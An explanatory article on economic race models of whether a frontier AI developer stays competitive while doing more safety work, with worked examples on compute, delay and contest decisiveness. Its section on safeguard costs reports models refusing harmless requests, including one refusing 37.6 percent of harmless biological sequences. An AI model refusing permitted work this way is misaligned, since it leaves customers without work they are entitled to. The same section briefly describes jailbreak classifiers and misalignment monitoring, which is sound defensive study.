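# Race and increasing-returns models of whether one AI developer can afford extra safety work

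## The question and the basic parts of a race model

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best-known examples. They compete hard with one another, and each spends something on safety. Economists study such rivalries with race models, which are simplified mathematical accounts of competitors who each decide how fast to go, knowing that the others are deciding too. Early race models described firms racing for a patent. Researchers later adapted them to AI, mostly to explain why competing developers might neglect safety.

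The same models bear on the narrower, more practical question of whether a developer that does more safety work than its rivals stays competitive. Their answers differ widely, mostly because of a few different assumptions about how much a small lead is worth and how long it lasts.

The question became pressing in September 2026, when the leaders of the four biggest US developers endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Commentators doubted that any of them would go first. Connor Martin, a national-security fellow, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies seem to see a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, even though everyone would do better if all held back. Karpf (2026), in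 *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blamed "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". These two worries need different models to assess them.

### Where the compute goes

The main input of a frontier developer is compute, meaning chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. Some of it runs finished models that answer questions, write code and do other paid work for customers, which the industry calls inference. Some goes to capability research, which trains stronger models and tests better methods. The rest goes to safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Gan (2026), starts from the fact that all three uses draw on the same chips, so compute used for safety research is unavailable for serving customers or advancing the frontier.

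A developer can buy more chips, but not quickly. According to Anthropic's registration statement for its stock market listing, which Gan cites, the company secures most of its compute under multi-year commitments, well before using it, and demand has historically exceeded its capacity. Over a few months, a developer's supply of compute is therefore close to fixed, and extra safety work has to use compute that would otherwise go to research or customers.

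The border between safety and capability research is blurry. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects most research to mix the two. An experiment on making a model follow its instructions may also make it a better product. If it does, the developer gives up less than the compute recorded as safety work suggests.

A developer's safety tax is what it gives up, whether in speed, compute, product quality or revenue, by doing more safety work than it otherwise would. The idea comes from AI safety researchers such as Paul Christiano, who use "alignment tax" for what developers give up by building an AI system that does what they intend, rather than one that may not. In 2022, OpenAI researchers used that phrase more narrowly, for the drop in some standard test scores after they had trained a language model to follow instructions. By 2023, "safety tax"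 had appeared in the title of a paper on AI races by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager. The word "tax" is slightly misleading, since nobody imposes it and the developer largely chooses its size. The tax can also be in time and sales rather than compute. Anthropic's registration statement, as Gan reports it, describes delayed releases and limited initial access to models while safety measures caught up.

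Unilateral restraint is safety spending or slower development that one developer adopts without any commitment from its rivals. The problem is that the developer may fall behind them. A common rule, meaning a limit on development that binds every developer, mostly removes this problem because the developers it covers don't fall behind one another.

### One developer doubles its safety share

The rest of the argument uses one example. Three equal developers each put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into serving customers. One of them then doubles its safety share to 10 percent by cutting its research share to 45 percent.

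| | Capability research | Safety research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two rivals | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| The restrained developer | 45% | 10% | 45% |

The starting split is Gan's assumption and is only roughly realistic. Gan reads Anthropic's accounts as implying that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and cites an estimate that research and development made up about half of OpenAI's in 2025. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports a company estimate for a single week, in which safety work used 6 percent of research compute and therefore less than 6 percent of all compute.

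The restrained developer has given up a tenth of its research compute. Its customers notice nothing at first, because they still have 45 percent of the chips and the same models running on them, but its next models will arrive later. If it had taken those five percentage points of compute from customers instead, its new models would have arrived on schedule, but it would have had less to sell in the meantime. Both choices put the same compute into safety, and which hurts the developer more depends on what one means by staying competitive.

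### Four meanings of "competitive"

The most dramatic meaning is winning a prize, the extra value that goes to whoever wins the race, beyond what every surviving developer keeps. The prize might be a dominant position in the market for AI that outperforms human experts, or control of a technology that builds its own successors. At least one developer, Anthropic, seems to think about its business this way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the registration statement, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) takes the company to be claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, AI systems that build better AI systems.

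Keeping market share concerns sales from year to year and does not require that anyone ever wins. A developer whose models fall a little behind loses the customers who care most about having the best model but keeps those who choose by price, habit or reliability.

A third meaning is being able to finance the next model. The bills for compute come due before the model earns anything, and they do not shrink if sales disappoint. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has fixed commitments to its suppliers, while its customers can leave at any time. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. A company in that position could keep its market share and still be in trouble if the market grew more slowly than its bills. Investors matter as much as customers, and they may not tolerate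 a slowdown for long. Martin noted in the Council on Foreign Relations interview that AI stocks fell in the week after the September endorsements.

Success can also mean influence over the field, where rivals copy what a careful developer does. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes the aim of Anthropic, the company he runs, as a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety. This influence can occur without any change in sales, as when Anthropic promised outside evaluators employee-like access and OpenAI's chief executive said his company would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). It presumably also requires a minimum position in the race, since rivals have less reason to copy a developer far behind the frontier.

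A model built for one of these meanings can be useless for another. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies developers competing for a prize and deliberately leaves customer revenue out of what they are trying to maximise, to isolate the incentive to go faster. Suppose the restrained developer took the compute for its extra safety work from serving customers. In this model it would lose nothing, because its arrival date and its chances of winning would not change. Gan points out that customer compute has no value to a developer with these goals, so one that was free to choose its safety share would move that compute into safety. A real company that did so would soon have no sales to pay for its chips. This is not a flaw in the model as an account of the prize, but a result that safety is affordable in the model does not cover market share or financing.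 A model of annual sales has the opposite limitation. It might show the restrained developer losing a handful of customers but leave out the loss of its best chance at the prize that decides who is still in business ten years later.

### Ruinous, cheap or futile

Three conclusions about restraint recur in the debate. Restraint is ruinous when a small safety tax makes a developer lose most of its position, as it would if a company arrived one month late and the first to arrive had already captured the market. It is easy to bear when the tax barely weakens the developer's position, as it would if the same delay drove away a few customers who came back for the next model. It is futile when the developer can bear the tax but total risk barely falls, as would happen if its own models became safer while two rivals that accounted for most of the danger carried on as before.

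Whether restraint is futile is a separate question from whether it would ruin the developer or set it back only slightly, though people often argue against restraint by switching between the two. Futility concerns the world's risk, and should be judged by comparing what one developer's restraint achieves with what the same limit would achieve if it bound every developer. In the main scenario of Gan's race model, futility is fairly mild. One developer that stops nearly all capability research achieves a little over a quarter of the risk reduction that the same limit would bring if it bound all three developers.

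### The parts of a race model

Every race model needs a rule for what the competitors will do. The usual rule is Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. If the 50–5–45 split is an equilibrium, a developer cannot serve its goals better by moving to 45–10–45 while its rivals stay put. The loss from moving may be tiny, though, because the definition only rules out a gain. The definition also takes the developer's goals as given. If the model leaves out something the developer cares about, or something that safety earns, restraint may look worse for the developer than it is. An equilibrium also isn't necessarily a good outcome, and all three companies might prefer a common rule to the race.

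A race model has to specify how large the prize is. Gan assumes that the prize is half of all the value at stake and that the three developers split the other half equally, so the winner ends up with four times as much as each loser. The loser's portion matters a good deal for the argument about restraint, because a company that would still have a decent business after losing has less to fear from a delay.

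A contest function turns the competitors' speeds or arrival dates into each one's chance of winning the prize. Three developers who arrive together each have a one-in-three chance. If one of them is a month late, its chance depends on the contest's decisiveness, κ (kappa), which measures how strongly a small head start raises the chance of winning. When κ is zero, the winner is chosen at random, so the late developer still has a one-in-three chance. When κ is very high, the first to arrive almost certainly wins, and a month's delay is as bad as a year's. Much of the dispute over whether restraint is ruinous is about where the AI industry lies between these extremes, and nobody can measure κ directly.

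Hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month gives a chance of about 11 percent over a year, rather than 12, because each month's risk counts only if the earlier months passed safely. In AI race models the catastrophe is typically a loss of human control over AI, and it ruins every developer, whichever one caused it. A developer that goes faster therefore endangers its rivals' businesses as well as its own, and slowing down helps protect them all. Patent-race models use the same kind of rate, called the arrival rate, for the chance per unit of time that a developer makes the breakthrough, given that it has not yet done so.

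The last part is increasing returns, the property of a market or technology in which being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. AI has at least two plausible sources of increasing returns: better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, and they speed up the research that produces their successors. If either effect is strong, the restrained developer's lag grows from this year to the next, and a safety tax that looked small at first turns out to be ruinous later. Spillovers have the opposite effect. A spillover is progress by one developer that its rivals obtain without paying its full cost, through publication, imitation or staff who change jobs. The AI Futures Project discusses one such channel, distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. The compounding exponent θ (theta) measures the net effect. Below 1, a relative lag shrinks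 from one model generation to the next; at 1, it persists; above 1, it grows.

Working out where the restrained developer ends up takes seven steps.

1. Measure the cost, by turning five points of research compute into months of delay, weaker products or lost revenue.
2. Choose a race model. Some treat the race as a single contest, others as a patent race that unfolds over time, and the same delay can do very different damage in each.
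3. Add market feedback, to find out whether the lag grows or fades, and look for evidence on which it has done so far.
4. Count what safety earns or saves, since customers may pay for reliability and accidents are expensive.
5. Add a catastrophe that would ruin all three developers.
6. Predict how the two rivals respond. They might speed up to exploit the opening, or ease off because the pressure on them has dropped.
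7. Test the result by changing the assumptions one at a time and seeing which of them overturns the verdict.

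## Measuring what extra safety work costs a developer

Different kinds of extra safety work require a developer to give up different things. A developer may move compute into safety research, as the restrained developer in the running example does. It may delay releasing a finished model while testers look for dangerous behaviour. It may remove abilities or make the model refuse more requests, which makes the product less useful to customers. Or it may forgo revenue, for instance by selling a new model to a few trusted customers before everyone else.

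Extra safety work can set a developer back in ways measured in percentages of compute, weeks, test scores and dollars. To use these measurements in a race model, one mostly has to convert them into months of delay, meaning how much later the developer reaches a given level of capability than it would have without the extra work. If a safety test halts all research, the delay at first equals the length of the halt. If a restriction makes a model less capable, one can estimate the delay by finding how long ago the developer's unrestricted models were equally weak. For lost revenue, one can estimate the delay from the chips the money would have bought. The conversion is best developed for compute moved to safety work, so this section covers it first.

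### From a share of compute to months

The formula comes from Gan's race model. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering work in machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer that keeps half its compute in capability research takes 18 months to finish the race, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project. The developer's compute doubles every six months, regardless of how it uses that compute. Research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling the compute doubles the speed. Gan assumed this square root rather than estimating it from data.

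Call the percentage of compute in capability research x, and the number of months to the finish T. If compute doubles every six months, its square root doubles every twelve. Adding up a developer's research capacity from the start to month T therefore gives a total proportional to

√x × (2^(T/12) − 1)

Reaching the finish takes the same total for every developer. Better models do speed up research, tenfold by the end of the period, but everyone gets the same boost at the same capability, so it drops out of the comparison. At full speed x is 50 and T is 18, which makes the bracket 2^1.5 − 1, or about 1.83. A developer with any other share must reach the same total, so

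√x × (2^(T/12) − 1) = √50 × 1.83

and solving for the finish date gives

T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50/x))

Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent moves the finish from 18 months to 22.1. The restrained developer, with a research share of 45 percent, finishes in 18.6 months under the formula, so doubling its safety share delays it by about 0.6 months, or 18 days. When it has an equally capable model to work with, its research runs about 5 percent slower than its rivals', because its research share is 0.9 times theirs and the square root of 0.9 is about 0.95.

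The delay depends only weakly on the assumptions. It would be 0.8 months if speed rose in proportion to compute, and 0.4 months if speed rose with compute to the power of 0.3 instead of 0.5 (the square root). A race of 9 or 36 months gives about the same range.

Measuring the delay in months can understate the gap in quality, though. Gan's capability scale runs from 0 at the start of the race to 1 at the finish, and a developer at full speed covers the second half in only about three months. On the day the rivals reach 1, the restrained developer would be at about 0.84. Customers comparing the models that week would see a clear difference, even though the restrained developer would close the gap in 18 days if its rivals made no further progress.

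### Why growing compute softens the delay

That 0.6 is small largely because compute grows. A slower developer reaches each stage later, when it owns more chips, which partly makes up for its smaller share. The table compares Gan's formula with two cruder calculations that ignore this growth.

| Research share | Delay with growing compute | Delay with constant compute | Delay if compute were constant and speed fell in proportion to the share |
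|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.6 months | 1.0 months | 2.0 months |
| 40% | 1.3 months | 2.1 months | 4.5 months |
| 25% | 4.1 months | 7.5 months | 18 months |

A result in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) illustrates the mechanism. Suppose a developer does no capability research for a year while its compute quadruples. One eighth of its chips now equals the half it would have used at the start, so with that eighth it can follow the full-speed path exactly, one year late. The developer is still a year behind, but because its compute has grown, the research takes a much smaller share of it and leaves the rest for other uses.

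By the same reasoning, the restrained developer can never fall more than about four weeks behind, however long the race lasts. Compute grows by a ninth in about 28 days, so 45 percent of its chips today equals 50 percent of what it had 28 days ago, and its research compute always matches what its rivals had four weeks earlier. It is only 18 days behind at month 18 because it was already doing research during the first four weeks.

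This ceiling holds only if the restrained developer's compute grows as fast as its rivals', so it fails if lost sales leave less money for chips. Gan calls a six-month doubling time a fast case, based on how quickly Anthropic's compute spending grew between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Slower growth would move the delay towards the one month in the table's third column.

### One-off and repeated costs

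If a developer permanently moves five points of compute to safety work, its delay grows from zero. It reaches the full-speed developer's month-6 model about eight days late, and the finish 18 days late. If it instead stops capability research completely for the first month and then goes back to 50 percent, the delay shrinks from a month to about 11 days at the finish. The same halt just before the finish causes a full month's delay, because no time remains for growing compute to shorten it.

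Testing before a release can cause either a fixed delay or a growing one. If researchers work on the next model while testers examine the current one, two weeks of testing make each release two weeks late, and the lag never grows. If the next training run has to wait for the test results, the delays add up. After four models in a row, the developer could be nearly eight weeks behind, minus any time made up by growing compute.

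The developer loses more time if it also keeps the untested model from its own researchers, who would have used it to speed up their work. In Gan's scenario this effect is fairly weak. The finish would be delayed by a year only if researchers had to work with models 21 months out of date.

### Who pays, customers or research?

Taking the five percentage points from customers instead would have avoided the delay but worsened service. In his paper on allocating compute, Gan values customer service as the square root of the compute used to provide it. Cutting the customers' share from 45 to 40 percent would therefore reduce that value by 5.7 percent, equivalent to losing about one month of service over the 18 months.

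Gan asks which source of compute for extra safety work would give a regulator the most risk reduction for the least lost service. The answer depends on whether research chips can serve customers as soon as the race is over. If they can, customers gain a lot from the finish and lose a lot from delay, so the compute should come from customer service. If the chips are poorly suited to serving customers, delay loses little service, and research should give up compute as well. The break-even point is where customers get 63.5 percent of compute after the finish. Anthropic's registration statement offers some support for the first case by describing the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool", and for the second by warning that the company may end up with infrastructure that doesn't fit its needs.

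Research's share of compute and the assumed value of service can also reverse the answer. When research takes more than about 64 percent of compute, each percentage point taken from it causes less delay, and the compute for safety work should come from research whatever happens to the chips afterwards. Anthropic's accounts for early 2026 seem to put it above that level, although the figure combines research with free users and internal use. The assumption that the value of service grows with the square root of compute matters even more. If the value levels off faster than that, taking compute from customers soon sacrifices a lot of value, and the compute should come from research. Gan describes this curve as a choice about how to value services rather than an estimate, so the 63.5 percent figure is not reliable.

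A company would calculate this differently from the regulator in Gan's model, because it cares about lost sales rather than lost service. The model has no prices, so it leaves out sales, and it includes rivals only as a 12-month limit on delay. A developer loses less by taking the resources for safety work from customers if 18 days of lead are worth more to it than a ninth of its serving capacity, which depends on the race it is in.

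### What safeguards cost in use

The best-measured safety costs are those of the filters that developers put around models already in use. In 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers, smaller models that read a conversation and block harmful content, against jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safety training. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers raised compute costs by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

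Within about a year, the added compute had fallen to roughly 1 percent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The new system also stops more attacks than the old one, and it refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests over a month of real traffic. The saving came from using very little compute to check most conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first built a better classifier that used 50 percent more compute than the old system. They then added a small classifier that screened all traffic and passed only about a tenth of it to the better one, which cut compute by a factor of 5.4. Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the main model has already produced while writing its answer. The final system used less than a fortieth of the compute that the better classifier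 used on its own.

In the running example, the 2025 version would have been a serious burden. It would have added 23.7 percent to the 45 percent of compute that serves customers, which is 10.7 percentage points of total compute and twice what the restrained developer's extra safety research uses. If that compute had come from capability research, the delay would have been 1.4 months. The newer version takes less than half a point and would cause a delay of a day and a half. These figures may not generalise, because both versions guard only against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a filter for every kind of misuse would have much more to catch.

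Wider monitoring may be cheap too, at least when it only flags conversations and doesn't block them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which Anthropic's model Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the check needs only a short instruction and a few words of output. It caught 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger and more expensive classifier flagged, and wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless ones. A wrong flag takes up a reviewer's time, but the customer still gets an answer.

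Average refusal rates are a poor measure of how refusals affect the customers who encounter them most. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for dangerous biological sequences, found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6 percent of the harmless sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 with 6.6 percent. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused neither the harmless sequences nor the toxins. A biotechnology company that had 37.6 percent of its harmless sequences refused would probably look for another supplier, even if the model rarely refused other customers.

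Safety work affects a developer's competitive position only to the extent that it costs more than what its rivals bear. According to *Exstill* (2026), a chip design paper that surveys current practice, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all described how they screen their traffic. If all three have the same 1 percent overhead, none falls behind the others because of it.

### What safety training does to ability

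Safety training changes the model itself, and early measurements found that it could sharply reduce reasoning accuracy. The experiments in *Safety Tax* (2025) took models that had already learned to reason step by step and trained them to refuse harmful requests. With a dataset of blunt refusals, accuracy on reasoning tests fell by 15.2 points in one model and 14.6 in another. A gentler dataset reduced accuracy less but left the models less safe than the blunt refusals did.

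Later work suggests that much of this loss came from the training method. Safety training usually relies on answers written by people or by a different model, and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether the mismatch between those answers and the model's own output caused the loss. Compared with training on the original answers, rewriting them to resemble the model's own output raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 percent with one dataset and 21.2 percent with another, without making the models less safe. Reasoning accuracy fell further the more the training data differed from the model's own output.

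Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, report completely removing the loss in reasoning ability in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They train for safety and reasoning together. At each step, they compute the small change to the model that would most improve safety and the one that would most improve reasoning. When the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. The guarantee that this protects reasoning is approximate because it holds only for small steps.

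Sun and colleagues define the tax as the model's reasoning score before safety training minus its score afterwards, or zero if the score went up. But the model also practised reasoning during the training, and the same compute spent on reasoning alone might have raised the score further. A developer in a race would miss out on that gain too. Sun and colleagues make this stricter comparison when they analyse a single training step, but not in their overall measure. Still, a competent developer can probably avoid a loss anywhere near 15 points.

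### Removing an ability on purpose

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download and run. To limit misuse, Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text. It also removed such material from the practice tasks the model learned from, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Moonshot trained a version without these cuts for comparison, so the effect of the cuts can be measured unusually cleanly. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the uncut version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks in the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, and the released model solved 81 percent.

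The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33.3 percent. The cuts therefore erased about a sixth of the improvement between the two models, which very roughly equals a sixth of the time between them. They also moved Moonshot from ahead of a rival open model from DeepSeek to behind it on hacking, since that model scored 85.7 percent by Moonshot's own count.

Few customers choose a model for its ability to break into software. On a test of general coding, Constantin reports 65.7 percent for K3.1 Pro, just below the 66.4 percent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. That suggests the cuts did little harm to the skills that bring in most of the revenue. But the reported figures don't include a coding score for the uncut version, so the cuts could have lowered K3.1 Pro's score by a few points.

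### Costs that nobody has measured

Some known costs have no public figures. OpenAI monitors its model Astra for signs of misalignment whenever customers have it use software tools, and *Exstill* cites the company as saying that this takes significant compute, but gives no amount. There seems to be no public record of how many weeks safety tests add to a typical release, or of how many customers leave after a model wrongly refuses a request. The share of compute used for safety also doesn't include the time of skilled researchers who could have worked on capabilities instead.

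The largest gap in the evidence is lost revenue, because nobody has published an estimate of the sales a developer loses by releasing a model late or to a restricted group. The effect of lost revenue on research speed is easier to estimate. If a developer lost 1 percent of its revenue and cut its research compute by 1 percent as a result, Gan's formula would give a research delay of less than two days. Large losses would matter more, especially to a company with fixed chip bills.

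The conversion into months is untested. No frontier developer has published an experiment in which it cut one team's compute and measured how much that team slowed down.

### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count a cost twice. The restrained developer's five points of compute and its 18 days of delay are the same cost in different units. Any sales lost to the delay belong in the race model's results, and subtracting them at the start as well makes restraint look worse than it is. When safety tests run on chips already included in the 10 percent safety share, only the waiting is an extra cost.

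The restrained developer's 10 percent cut in research compute slows it by less than 10 percent. People also tend to treat a share of compute as an equal share of speed, which would put the developer's finish in month 20 and make the estimated delay more than three times too long.

Finally, an estimate will be too high if it ignores safety work that also improves the product. Suppose two of the five percentage points moved to safety improve capabilities as much as ordinary research would. The restrained developer then has the equivalent of 47 percent in research, and its delay falls from 18 days to about 11. This doesn't count anything customers might pay for a safer model.

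## Choosing a race model: contests decided once

How much the restrained developer loses by finishing 18 days late depends on what determines the winner. The simplest models treat the race as a single contest in which each developer chooses its precautions once and one developer wins.

### Racing to the Precipice

Many later models of AI races build on *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), a short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Chance sets c somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

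score = c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The safety level is therefore a probability, not a share of compute like the 5 or 10 percent in the running example.

If a team wins safely, it gets a payoff of 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. A disaster leaves every team with 0. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Between companies, enmity can simply reflect how the market divides the money. In Gan's model, the winner gets four times as much as each loser, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.75.

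### How much safety a lead can buy

Suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities and that the most capable team leads the runner-up by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses a safety level s, the runner-up can match its score only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up gives way if

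(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, because a win is worthless after a disaster. It therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead Δ is at least e.

With an enmity of 0.75 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To match the leader's score, the runner-up would have to accept a 90 percent chance of disaster. Winning would then be worth 0.1 to the runner-up, the same as letting the leader win (a quarter of 0.4).

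In this model, a team can take precautions only as far as its lead allows. The three developers in the running example are equal, so none has a lead, none takes any precautions, and the winner is certain to cause a disaster. If one of them took even the smallest precaution, it would lose the race to one of the other two.

A smaller gap between winning and losing lets a developer do more safety work. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the firms pledged half the prize to causes they valued as highly as their own profits, enmity would halve, and the leader in the example would raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.8. Enmity would fall by less if the firms cared less about the causes.

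### Teams, information and skill

Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the risk of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have. The table applies their formulas with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2.

| Number of teams | Risk if no team knows any capability, even its own | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
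| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk because each one has less to lose by being careless. When teams know nothing about capabilities, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, however many rivals it has. The added danger matters to that team only if it wins, which has probability 1/n with n teams. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of μ/(en), so each team chooses less safety when there are more teams.

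Knowledge raises the risk because teams can tell when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows its runner-up is close. The ranking of the last two columns can reverse when enmity is low, and later models differ on whether openness between rivals is dangerous at all. The effect of extra teams can also reverse if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks and the winner of a large field is rarely weak.

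The maximum capability, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, teams differ widely in capability and gain little by skimping on safety. With three fully informed teams, raising μ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk from 53 to 32 percent. Halving enmity has the same effect, because with full information only the ratio of μ to enmity matters. When μ is close to zero, skill hardly matters and every team drops its precautions.

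### What the scoring rule assumes

In the Armstrong model, the higher score always wins, even if only by a thousandth. The model therefore excludes the effects of a lucky experiment, a failed training run or a customer who prefers the slower company's product. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, applied the model to two rival states and changed only this rule, replacing it with a contest function in which a higher score only makes victory more likely. The function's decisiveness, m, is measured per unit of score.

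For two equal rivals that know each other's capabilities, their payoffs imply a simple formula. If one rival adds a little safety, it gains that amount in the half of cases in which it wins. It also loses some chance of winning, at a rate of m/4, and each lost win costs it e times the safety level. These effects balance at

s = 2/(e × m)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With an enmity of 0.75, equal rivals choose complete safety when m is below about 2.7, a level of 0.53 when m is 5, and 0.27 when m is 10. As m grows without limit, safety falls to zero, as in the Armstrong model. The result that equal developers take no precautions therefore depends on the all-or-nothing rule, and even a moderate amount of luck overturns it.

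Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find a similar pattern in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where two states each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. The less certain the states are that a sprint would succeed, the wider the range of conditions in which each would pause out of self-interest. Real people seem to behave similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) cites earlier tournament experiments in which participants often took greater risks when the contest was closer to winner-take-all.

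### From months of delay to a chance of winning

Gan's contest function uses arrival dates instead of scores. Its form follows from two assumptions. The first is that the odds between two developers depend only on the gap between their arrival dates, so the odds stay the same if both arrive a month earlier. The second is that adding a third competitor doesn't change the odds between the first two.

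Write f(d) for the odds in favour of a developer with a head start of d months over a rival. Suppose A arrives a months before B, and B arrives b months before C. The odds of A against C must equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C, so

f(a + b) = f(a) × f(b)

The only steadily rising function with this property is an exponential, f(d) = e^(κd), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 rather than enmity. Each month of head start therefore multiplies the odds against a rival by e^κ. With several developers, the chance of winning for one that arrives in month T is

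p = e^(−κT) ÷ (the sum of e^(−κT) over all developers)

Economists call this the logit form. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, review another way to derive it, which shows what κ means. Each contestant's performance is its effort plus random luck, and the best performance wins. If the luck follows the extreme-value distribution, a skewed bell curve, the chances of winning take exactly the logit form. When effort means arriving early, the luck has a standard deviation of about 1.28/κ months. Gan's κ of 0.075 gives a standard deviation of about 17 months, nearly as long as the 18-month race, while a κ of 1 gives less than six weeks.

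Gan's formula gives the chance of winning the commercial prize, not of arriving first, so the seventeen months of luck cover research, pricing, product design and customers who wait for a rival's model. Seventeen months would be a strange amount of luck for research alone.

The restrained developer arrives 0.6 months after two rivals who are level with each other. Its odds against each of them are e^(−0.6κ) to 1, so its chance of winning is

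p = e^(−0.6κ) ÷ (2 + e^(−0.6κ))

When κ is 0.075, this is 0.956 ÷ 2.956, or 32.3 percent. The last column of the table uses Gan's prize, which gives the winner two thirds of the total value and each loser a sixth.

| κ per month | Effect of a one-month head start on the odds | Chance of winning when 0.6 months late | Loss of expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 33% | 0% |
| 0.075 | × 1.08 | 32% | 1.5% |
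| 0.3 | × 1.35 | 29% | 6% |
| 1 | × 2.7 | 22% | 18% |
| 3 | × 20 | 8% | 39% |
| No limit (first to arrive always wins) | certain win | 0% | 50% |

The same 18 days can therefore cost the developer almost nothing or half of its expected earnings. The loss reaches a tenth of those earnings when κ is about 0.53, meaning that a one-month head start multiplies the odds of winning by 1.7. Anyone who calls this much restraint ruinous has to believe that a month's head start raises the odds by considerably more than that, or that losers get much less than a sixth.

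Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed the logit form as an alternative to an older form from the economist Gordon Tullock, in which the odds depend on the ratio of the contestants' efforts, raised to some power. A contestant that makes no effort against a rival that makes some is sure to lose in Tullock's form but still has a chance in Hirshleifer's. Hirshleifer's form therefore fits contests where the winner can't seize everything.

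With an exponent of 1, the ratio form implies that restraint barely lowers a developer's chance of winning. The restrained developer's research runs at 95 percent of its rivals' speed, so its chance of winning is 0.95 ÷ 2.95, again about 32 percent. The exponent would have to be about 10 to lower the chance to 23 percent. According to Jia and colleagues, economists often keep the exponent at or below 1 to make sure that the model has an equilibrium. A modeller who does the same for an AI race assumes a flat contest, perhaps without intending to.

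### When safety or compute gets cheaper

The models so far treat the tradeoff between safety and performance as fixed. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of what happens when safety requires giving up less performance. It starts from a curve that gives the best performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so that a system with the same performance is less dangerous. Developers can also use the breakthrough to build a more powerful system at the old level of risk, and competition gives them a reason to.

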